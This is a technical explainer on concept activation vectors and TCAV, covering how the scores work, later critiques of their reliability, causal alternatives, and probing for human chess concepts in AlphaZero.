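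Schnoor and colleagues note that a TCAV score of 0 can mean either that the concept lowers the class score on every picture or that it has no effect, because step 6 counts only positive values. Sensitivities of exactly zero are rare in practice, because a CAV estimated from a limited number of pictures is always slightly off, which can turn a true zero into a small positive or negative number. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) therefore takes 0.5 as the expected score for a network insensitive to the concept, though it also reports that CAVs from linear classifiers can give quite arbitrary scores in such cases.

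### The score keeps only the sign

Suppose the four photographs had sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5. Three are positive, so the TCAV score is again 0.75. The average of all four is −1.24, so a small step towards the concept lowers the class score on average. The TCAV score measures only the share of pictures on which the effect is positive, however small, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that the concept is "75% important", or even that it favours the class overall.

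Kim and colleagues note that the TCAV score ignores the magnitude of the sensitivity, and say that one could use a measure that includes it. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for estimating how real-world concepts affect language models, follows this suggestion and uses the raw sensitivity. According to *Best of both worlds* (2021), TCAV counts signs because the scale of the derivatives has no fixed meaning. Nobody knows beforehand what a large sensitivity would be, and the derivatives are hard to compare or combine.

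*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, from the software library Captum, gives some idea of the problem. It runs the method on 50 zebra photographs and prints both versions of the score, using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path of inputs, instead of the plain gradient. At one layer of GoogLeNet, stripes had a positive effect on all 50 photographs with either of two sets of random pictures. Changing the set cut the magnitude by about half, from 2.20 to 1.08. The count did not change, although a count at 100% has little room to show a difference.

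Schnoor and colleagues propose a compromise that replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(*αS*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A sensitivity close to zero then counts as about half a vote. With *α* = 1, the three values of 0.01 count as 0.504 each and the −5 as practically nothing, which gives a score of 0.38 instead of 0.75. As *α* grows, the curve approaches a step and the result approaches ordinary TCAV. The compromise still caps large effects, so with *α* = 1, −5 and −50 count almost the same.

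Even if the magnitude is kept, the derivative can be small for a concept the network relied on heavily. Once the effect of stripes has levelled off, for example, slightly more of them may barely change the score. *Best of both worlds* describes this *saturation*, and adds that a high derivative shows only that the gradient lines up with the CAV, not how much that direction contributed to the decision. TCAV measures how the score would change if the activations moved slightly along the CAV, which is narrower than explaining why the network predicted "zebra".

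### Telling a concept from a random direction

A CAV trained on random pictures can also get a high TCAV score. In the worked example, the vector (0, 1), which points along unit 2 alone, has a positive sensitivity on all four photographs, so its TCAV score is 1, higher than the score for stripes. The opposite vector, (0, −1), scores 0. A single high score is therefore poor evidence that a concept matters to the prediction, because many directions that don't correspond to any particular concept will get one.

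Repeating the test helps to separate the two cases. If both sets of pictures are random, a vector and its reverse are equally likely. Swapping the sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1 (if no sensitivity is exactly zero), so the average over many runs should be near 0.5. With real pictures of stripes, the vector should point in roughly the same direction each time.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random pictures. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores, with an average of 0.5 as the null hypothesis. The test statistic is

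*t* = (*m* − 0.5) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *m* is the mean of the scores, *s* their standard deviation and *n* the number of runs. The test is two-sided because a concept that consistently lowers the class score also counts as a finding. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, makes the test stricter. With two hypotheses, as in their paper, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

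The test removed some misleading results, such as a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. Across all the CAVs that passed, "striped" was the most important texture for zebras.

Passing the test shows that a score is stable, but the score may not be large. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, then *t* is about 4.5, twice what the corrected threshold requires, even though stripes help on barely more than half of the pictures. As Nicolson and colleagues describe the procedure, each run uses new random pictures but the same concept pictures, so agreement among 500 runs doesn't show whether another set of striped pictures would give the same answer.

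Later users have changed the details of the significance test. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and use Welch's t-test, with a threshold of 0.01, to compare their scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random sets. They therefore measure the null value instead of assuming it, and they find that it is often very close to 0.5. The Captum tutorial uses only four random sets and a threshold of 0.05.

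Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how many runs TCAV needs, both mathematically and in experiments on images, text and tables. They describe a user who gets a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so cannot tell whether the concept matters. The variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/*N* for *N* random pictures, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as pictures were added. They attribute this to pictures whose sensitivity is close to zero, where a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign. Averaging the score over *s* separate runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/*s*, so they recommend dividing a fixed supply of random pictures among many runs of modest size.

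Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the pictures to train one accurate CAV and then applying their smooth score. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different scores. Repeated runs make sense for a score that counts signs, because it jumps at zero. The smooth score has no such jump, so it doesn't need repeated runs.

### Comparing two concepts directly

Related concepts tend to have similar CAVs. Pictures of brown hair and black hair both contain hair, faces and people, and a classifier can use any of these to tell either set from random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore also train the classifier to separate one concept from another. The resulting *relative CAV* points from black hair to brown hair and leaves out most of what the two sets share. With more than two concepts, they train the classifier to separate each concept from a mixture of the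 others, such as striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones.

The difference of means shows what the comparison does to *S*. Let *μ*_C, *μ*_D and *μ*_R be the average activations for concept C, concept D and random pictures. Then

*μ*_C − *μ*_D = (*μ*_C − *μ*_R) − (*μ*_D − *μ*_R)

Since *S* is a dot product with the gradient, the relative sensitivity is the sensitivity to C minus the sensitivity to D, as long as the vectors aren't rescaled. If stripes have a sensitivity of 0.2 and dots 0.5, the relative value for stripes is −0.3, even though stripes on their own raise the class score. The relation holds only loosely for vectors from trained classifiers, but there too a high relative score can mean either that the first concept raises the class score or that the second lowers it. Swapping the two concepts reverses the vector, so their scores add up to 1, apart from exact zeros, and can't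 both be high.

Relative CAVs are better for comparing concepts, such as stripes and dots, than for testing whether one concept matters at all. Kim and colleagues used them in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and eye disease, so those results are better read as comparisons between concepts.

### Zebras, aprons and ping-pong balls

Before testing any predictions, Kim and colleagues checked whether CAVs matched the intended concepts. They sorted pictures by how closely their activations pointed in a CAV's direction, using pictures that had not been used to train it. Sorting striped pictures by a CAV for "CEO" put pinstripes at the top, and sorting neckties by a CAV for "model women" put women wearing neckties there. They also generated images that strongly activated CAVs for knitted textures, corgis and huskies, and the images looked recognisably like those concepts. The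 pinstripe result also suggests that the "CEO" vector partly represents suits. A CAV picks up whatever distinguishes the example pictures, including features the user did not have in mind.

They then applied TCAV to two widely used classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. Using only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had noticed arms in images generated to represent dumbbells, and TCAV quantified that observation.

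The networks were also sensitive to gender and race, although nobody had given them these as labels. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one of the race concepts was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", an association that an earlier study had found by a different method. This kind of result is probably the most useful for someone auditing a classifier, who couldn't tell from a class label such as "apron" that gender plays a part. The result shows only that the apron score rises when activations move in the direction that separates one collection of pictures from another. Those collections may also differ in clothing or background, so the result doesn't establish that the network has a category for race or gender.

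Most of these results match what people would have guessed. This is encouraging but only moderately strong evidence, because a researcher who already expects stripes to matter for zebras will accept a high score and look for a mistake if the score is low.

In a small experiment, Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on *adversarial examples*, images altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The network classified as zebras 100% of the images made from random noise and 99% of those made from photographs of other things. The TCAV scores for "striped" were distributed differently for these images than for real zebras. The network can therefore give the same answer with a different sensitivity to stripes, which could in principle be used to flag suspicious inputs. Kim and colleagues say that this may not be enough to build a defence on.

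### A test with an approximately known answer

Checking TCAV against something better than intuition requires a network whose reliance on a concept is known. Kim and colleagues approximated this by writing captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. A picture of a cab might have the word "cab" along the bottom, so a network could learn to classify it by the vehicle, the word or both. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At 0% noise the caption was always right, and at 30% each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word such as "rabbit".

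Testing each network on pictures without captions showed approximately how much it relied on the captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high could classify from the photograph alone, while one whose accuracy collapsed had depended on the words. Separately, the researchers trained one CAV for each class's photographs and one for its captions. For the caption CAVs, they used pictures with the caption intact and all other pixels shuffled.

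For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high at every noise level. The networks had relied on the photograph even when the caption was always correct. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the photograph. Accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept rose together as the noise increased.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the accuracy test does not involve CAVs. But high accuracy without captions shows only that a network could do without them, and a network that used both the image and the caption might look the same as one that ignored the caption. The comparison also covers only four networks, and it matches the rise and fall of two curves without measuring how closely they agree. Finally, photographs differ from captions much more obviously than stripes differ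 from zigzags, which makes this an easy case.

### Can people get the same answer from saliency maps?

Kim and colleagues used the caption networks to test whether saliency maps would have led people to the same conclusion. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and chose two of the networks, those with 0% and 100% noise, and two kinds of saliency map. Each worker did six tasks on one network, covering three classes and both kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the photograph and the caption each were to the network on a 10-point scale and how confident they were on a 5-point scale.

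Workers using the maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or rated the wrong one as more important. For the network with perfect captions, they rated the caption as more important to identifying cabs, although the network relied on the photograph. Workers were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map pointed them to the right answer, the other kind did not.

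These results are bad for saliency maps, at least for this question and for people without training. They are less informative about TCAV than the side-by-side presentation suggests, because no worker saw a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues compared people's reading of the maps with TCAV's output, which is already one number per concept. They did not test whether people would draw the right conclusions from those numbers or take 0.75 to mean "75% important".

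### Diabetic retinopathy

The last application was to a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades ran from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). Doctors grade such photographs by looking for signs that include microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. These signs could be used directly as concepts, and a medical expert could say which ones should matter at each level.

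At level 4, the TCAV scores largely matched the doctors' judgment. They were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for one that is not diagnostic.

At level 1, the scores only partly matched doctors' knowledge. Microaneurysms, which are typical of this mild stage, scored high, as they should. But so did HMA, a category of aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher level and that appears more often at level 2. Kim and colleagues connect this with the network's known error of often grading level 1 cases as level 2. After seeing the results, the expert said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

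This is a good example of what TCAV offers a specialist. She could discuss the network in terms of the signs she uses herself, and spot a disagreement without understanding gradients. The proposed link to the network's errors is less convincing. A high TCAV score for HMA at level 1 means that more HMA would raise the network's output for level 1, which by itself should make the network more likely to grade such a case correctly. To explain why it chose level 2 instead, one would have to show that HMA raises the level 2 output even more on the same photographs. That may well be true, and TCAV's sensitivities could help to test it, but the level 1 TCAV scores alone do not show it. Kim and colleagues suggest that experts could use such findings to correct a network, though they did not retrain this one to see whether its grading improved.

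## What later tests of concept vectors found

Been Kim and colleagues mostly tried TCAV on cases whose answers people could guess beforehand. From 2019 on, researchers tested it more strictly, often on networks they had trained to rely on a particular cue or to ignore it. Kim, who led the original work, took part in two of these critical studies.

### Two collections of pictures, two different vectors

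A CAV for "dog" should be roughly the same whichever collection of dog pictures is used to train it. Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this on a scene-recognition network in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*. They trained CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once on each of two picture collections from Broden. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. A picture with the concept outscored one without it 92% of the time in the first collection and 88% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

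Yet the two vectors for the same concept were barely similar. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 or −0.04, so an average of 0.08 shows only weak agreement.

Network dissection has the same weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with each collection, and 60 of the units received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second.

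They suspect the cause is the make-up of the collections, since dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in one and 0.5% in the other. They advise using example pictures that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible, but it takes away some of TCAV's appeal, which was that users could use whatever pictures they had.

The choice of pictures without the concept also affects the results. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on a skin-cancer network for signs that dermatologists look for. With random pictures as the contrast, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was now more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. This similarity is expected when two vectors share a contrast set, particularly if both partly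 represent "has visible vessels". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither version could give meaningful TCAV scores. The scores had still looked medically sensible, with irregular signs counting towards malignancy, so plausible scores are weak evidence that the vectors are reliable.

### Why an accurate classifier can point the wrong way

Some of the disagreement between collections may come from the classifier. It is trained to separate the two groups of pictures, and a unit can help with that even if it contains no information about the concept.

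Suppose a layer has two units, and a concept adds 1 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2. The concept's direction is then (1, 0). Other things in the pictures, such as the lighting, also affect both units. Suppose this noise has a variance of 1 in each unit and a correlation of 0.8 between them, so bright pictures tend to raise both.

Now consider a classifier with weights (1, *c*). The concept raises its weighted sum by 1, whatever *c* is. The noise in the sum has the variance

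1 + 1.6*c* + *c*²

which is smallest where 1.6 + 2*c* = 0, at *c* = −0.8. The best linear classifier therefore points along (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the concept. Unit 2 contains no information about the concept, but it does measure the lighting, and subtracting 0.8 times its activation removes much of the lighting from unit 1. The variance drops from 1 to 0.36. If the noise is normally distributed and half the pictures show the concept, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

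The difference of means does not have this problem. The noise has the same average in both groups, so it cancels, and what remains is (1, 0). In general, for normal noise with the same covariance matrix Σ in both groups, the best classifier points along

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the average activations with and without the concept. The two methods agree if the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every unit, which real activations rarely satisfy.

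This can reverse a TCAV result. Suppose the later layers compute a class score of *h*₁ + 2*h*₂, whose gradient is (1, 2). Along the true concept direction the sensitivity is 1, so the concept raises the class score. Along the classifier's vector it is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Every picture then has a negative sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 0. Training the CAV 500 times on fresh random pictures would not help, because every run would have the same error and the wrong result would pass the significance test.

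The same arithmetic applies to the two picture collections. If the noise had a correlation of −0.8 in the second collection, that collection's classifier would point along (1, 0.8). The cosine between the two collections' vectors would then be 0.22, although the concept has the same direction in both.

Neuroscientists knew about this problem before TCAV existed. They train linear classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is seeing or hearing, and then want to know which areas respond. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, call it well known that maps of the classifier's weights are hard to interpret, partly because the signals correlate with each other. Haufe and colleagues published a remedy in 2014, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* describes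 as multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the signals and rescaling the result. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by the noise covariance gives (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), which lies along the concept again.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues applied this remedy to CAVs, citing Haufe and colleagues for it. They call the result a pattern-based CAV and prove that for a yes-or-no concept it is the difference of means. They also prove that correlated noise shifts the directions found by logistic regression and support vector machines, two common ways to train a linear classifier, away from the concept.

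To check this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues found the true direction by comparing activations for pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without a timestamp. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector was. The classifier's vector was better for detecting whether a picture contained the concept, so the choice between them depends on whether the aim is to detect a concept or to measure and change its effect.

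The benefits for TCAV are less certain. The team trained networks on synthetic birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the wing, and measured how far each TCAV score was from the neutral 0.5. The difference of means reached the maximum distance on all three networks, while the classifiers' vectors did so on only one. But the measure ignores the sign, so a method would also have reached the maximum if it had made wings appear to count against the winged class. On the third network, ResNet18, every method reached the maximum, possibly because only linear steps follow the tested layer, which forces every score to 0 or 1.

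Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to make networks unlearn the timestamp, by penalising sensitivity along the vector during further training. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence that came from the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54% with the best classifier vector. In ResNet18, the share barely changed with any vector. The difference of means raised ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with a misleading timestamp from 54% to 73%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 84% to 76%.

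### One layer and one part of the picture

Even a good concept vector generally has no equivalent in a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors equivalent if adding the first in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second in the later one. Suppose the step between the layers replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a unit with value 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to a unit with value −5 changes nothing, so no fixed vector in the later layer matches both cases. The researchers prove that equivalent vectors exist only if the step is linear, apart from a part that repeats each time the CAV is added to its input, which a trained network is very unlikely to have.

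TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. In a network trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, though both layers encoded shapes with over 93% accuracy. To see how common this is, the team computed an agreement score, which is 1 if the TCAV scores for all layers fall on the same side of the score for random vectors and 0 if they split evenly. On ResNet-50, the average was 0.87 over 16 concepts and 6 classes, and 14% of the results were at 0.5 or below. The layers usually agree, but testing only one can't show whether they do in a given case, so the team recommends testing several.

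*GCAV* (2025) merges the vectors from different layers into one global vector, using a training objective that reduces the variation of the scores between layers. This makes the scores more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that different layers represent different components of a concept. If so, forcing the layers to agree hides real differences between them.

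A related problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. It weights each place in the picture separately, so examples with stripes only on the left give a vector that means "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by plotting the length of the vector's weights at each position. In the skin-cancer network, the vector for "dark borders" depended mostly on the top edge. Randomly flipping the example pictures made its classifier more accurate, but the vector remained lopsided.

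They also used the effect to test whether a network's output depends on where a concept appears, by comparing vectors for the same concept in different positions. In a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", a vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while one for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors.

### Correlation taken for cause

Nicolson and colleagues also used the synthetic shapes to control which concepts occurred together. In one version of the data, colours and shapes varied independently, and only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for the class "striped triangles", as they should. In a second version, only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" also had a high score for the class. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so the team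 infers that it probably did not use redness.

That inference may be wrong, because redness is evidence for a triangle in the second version, and a network could give it some weight without making mistakes. Finding out requires changing a shape's colour and checking whether the network's output changes.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a measure:

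CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output for an image *I*, E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept *C* and leaving everything else the same. The team trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, and the team varied how strongly colour correlated with orientation. Because they generated the images themselves, they could recolour each bar and measure colour's true effect on the output.

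| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Estimate from a generative model | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The last two columns use different scales. TCAV's neutral value is 0.5, so a score of 0.76 is less wrong than it looks. The error was larger when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network still ignored colour completely, but the TCAV score was 1.

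The difference of means suggests how this can happen. If the example pictures come from the same biased data, 90% of the green bars are vertical but only 10% of the red ones. The vector from the red mean to the green mean then contains 80% of the difference between horizontal and vertical, and the class score responds to that part. Using the difference of means instead of a classifier's vector does not help, because orientation varies systematically with color and so does not average out. Example pictures with equal numbers of each combination of color and orientation would solve the problem, provided someone knows that these are the features to balance.

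Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept, for use with photographs that nobody can edit directly. The method's estimates were close to the true values for the bars and for scenes into which the team had pasted an object. The generator needs concept labels for training, and it learns from the same biased data as the classifier. They acknowledge that it might, for example, add cars when it is meant to add bicycles.

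### Cues that nobody thought to test

For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built networks that relied on cues they shouldn't use. In one dataset of hand X-rays, they put a hospital tag on every picture of a child before puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They accepted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to the class associated with it.

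TCAV revealed the fault when the researchers tested "tag" or "stripes" as a concept, but it had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it. More worryingly, when they tested only the ordinary medical concepts, as someone unaware of the cue would, the scores for a faulty network did not differ significantly from those for a sound one. That doesn't prove there was no difference, but an auditor would have seen no reason for alarm.

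Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5. Among people who had been warned about possible false cues, those who saw TCAV scores gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. Of the three methods tested, only TCAV led these people to reject the classifier. Without the warning, the median with TCAV was 3, and no method led people to a clear rejection. This is better evidence for TCAV than the original user study, in which nobody saw a TCAV score, but it only supports using TCAV to confirm a suspicion that someone already has. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of explanation methods in general, arguing that some may detect unknown cues.

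### How many concepts are worth testing?

One response is to test every concept that has labels and hope the false cue is among them. Ramaswamy and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about this.

Many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. On a measure of detection accuracy that corrects for label frequency, the median Broden concept scored 7.6% and the median scene class 37.5%. One explanation of "bathroom" (43.3%) used toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%) and bathtubs (11.1%), among others. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a network can hardly use bathtubs to recognise bathrooms if bathtubs are harder to recognise, and that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to detect than the class. The warning is useful, but the rule seems too strict, because several unreliable cues, such as a bathtub, tiles and a mirror, can together identify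 a bathroom fairly reliably.

The other reason is that people cannot make use of long lists of concepts. In one experiment, 125 crowd workers marked which concepts were present in a picture and then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted. With 8 concepts they found 72% of those present, and with 32 they found 57% and took more than twice as long. With 8 concepts they guessed the class correctly 65% of the time, hardly more than the 60% for people who saw only example pictures of each class. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

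Ramaswamy and colleagues call 32 concepts an upper bound, though this rests mainly on participants' preferences. The explanations in their study were also weighted sums of concepts, not TCAV scores. An auditor could have a program screen a thousand concepts and then read only the top ten, but the significance test would have to be much stricter.

### What better estimation cannot repair

Researchers have largely dealt with errors caused by poor estimates of the vector. Repeated runs or the smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues reduce random variation, and using the difference of means keeps correlated noise from skewing the vector. Testing several layers and flipping the images reveals most cases where results depend on layer or position, though it does not remove that dependence.

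TCAV remains vulnerable to deliberate tampering, which gives whoever supplies the examples some control over the result. *GCAV* reports an attack in which slightly altering the example pictures for "dotted" raised the TCAV score in one layer of GoogLeNet from 0.52 to 0.96. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) presents another attack on TCAV and notes that there is still no systematic understanding of how robust CAVs are.

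Even with an unlimited number of honest examples, the difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two collections. If the striped pictures mostly show fabric, the vector includes fabric. No calculation on those activations can remove it, because nothing in the data shows which part of the difference is stripes and which is cloth. Only more pictures can separate the two, such as striped animals and plain shirts, and someone has to think of collecting them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that probes have the same defect, because a concept's score includes the contribution of whatever correlates with it. The defect also affects a language-model probe trained on true and false sentences if the true ones are more familiar.

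## Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

In the experiments so far, people supplied the concepts and tested the network for them. Kim and colleagues ended their TCAV paper by suggesting that concept attribution might also help people improve at tasks where a network outperforms them. Two later studies, both co-written by Been Kim, pursued this idea with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

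AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores many continuations, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and picks a move.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

Image classifiers learn from photographs that people have sorted into human categories, so it is not very surprising that some of their units match human words. AlphaZero is a harder test of whether networks learn human concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in its network, with the search switched off (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

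The researchers defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. "Bishop pair" gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of these functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written human chess knowledge into its evaluation of a position. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

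In TCAV, a concept's meaning depends on which example pictures someone collects. Defining a concept as a function of the chess position specifies exactly which positions show it. Concepts can still be correlated, since a player with an extra queen usually has greater piece mobility too.

The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the activations after each of the network's 20 blocks of layers. Each activation vector *z* has 16,384 numbers. For every concept and block they trained a linear probe, *w·z* + *b*, to predict the concept's value, by minimising

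average squared error + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which makes the probe sparse and less able to memorise its training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's output also passes through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. McGrath and colleagues say that they adopted the approach of concept activation vectors, but they used only the classifier part and did not compute how the network's output changes along the probe's direction.

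They used *r*² to score the probes for numerical concepts on new positions. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the concept's average. If a concept has the values 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations to 2, so *r*² is 0.75. A probe that always predicts the average gets 0.

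### What, when and where

The team repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million training steps, which gave a grid of scores for each concept. The grid, which they called a what–when–where plot, shows what the network encodes, when in training this emerges and in which block.

Many of the plots look alike. The scores stay low in every block until about 32,000 training steps. After that they rise quickly over the first ten blocks or so and then level off. Some exceptions are more interesting:

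- Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move became steadily easier to read all the way through the network. Detecting this requires looking a move ahead, which the network was doing without any search.
- Stockfish's score for material, the total value of the pieces, became harder to read from the later blocks after 100,000 steps.
- Its score for threats became easier to read at first and then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger.

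The team fitted a second model that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of the result from Stockfish's concept scores alone, to find out how the concepts relate to the network's evaluation of a position. Material gained weight in this model from about 2,000 training steps, while the weights of king safety, threats and mobility became substantial only from about 32,000.

Kramnik assessed the games before seeing the other results, and his assessment is consistent with this. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to the weaker version's crude evaluation of material. The version from 64,000 steps then won 79 games against the one from 32,000, drew 20 and lost one, and he thought the main difference was king safety. His assessment is useful support because it doesn't depend on probes, though one expert's reading of the games is open to some interpretation.

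### How far the probes can be trusted

The plots also show, as controls, probes trained on the raw board and on the untrained network. In a third control, probes trained to predict random numbers scored zero everywhere. The high scores therefore reflect something the network learned in training.

Being able to read a concept from AlphaZero's activations with a probe does not show that the network uses it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) state in their preprint that their probes measure correlation, not causation. For example, probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from early blocks but not from the last one, and the score had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

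The team also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. They attribute this to a difference in how the two engines search. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the rest. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't have to anticipate it, because Stockfish searches further whenever an exchange is under way. A probe can therefore perform poorly because the human definition leaves out something the network takes into account.

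Networks that learn similar concepts can still play differently. A second training run produced very similar concept plots. But when the team compared four runs on a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, two networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave about the same probability to a different reply. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

The larger gap is in the later blocks. Most scores level off halfway through the network, so the remaining blocks are either selecting a move or computing something outside the list of concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell with depth in a different chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only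 50–65%. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". That is possible, but they may instead encode familiar concepts in a form that is harder to read, or drop information that no longer matters for choosing the move.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether one could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took up the question in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and published the final version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). All six researchers except Schut had worked on the McGrath study.

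A CAV needs examples with and without the concept, which nobody can collect for an unknown concept. Schut and colleagues let AlphaZero's search provide the contrast. From a given position, the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If the chosen line follows a plan, then some concept behind the plan should be more present along that line than along a rejected one. They look for a vector *v* that satisfies

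*v·z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v·z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations on the chosen and rejected lines. Among all such vectors they take the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a solution no small change can improve is also the best one overall. In practice the difference has to exceed some positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.

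Take a layer with two units, a margin of 1 and lines of two steps:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |

The conditions are 2*v*₁ ≥ 1 and 2*v*₁ − *v*₂ ≥ 1. The vectors (1, 1) and (0.5, 0) both satisfy them, but the absolute weights add up to 2 in the first and only 0.5 in the second. The method picks the vector with the smaller sum, (0.5, 0), which gives unit 2 zero weight.

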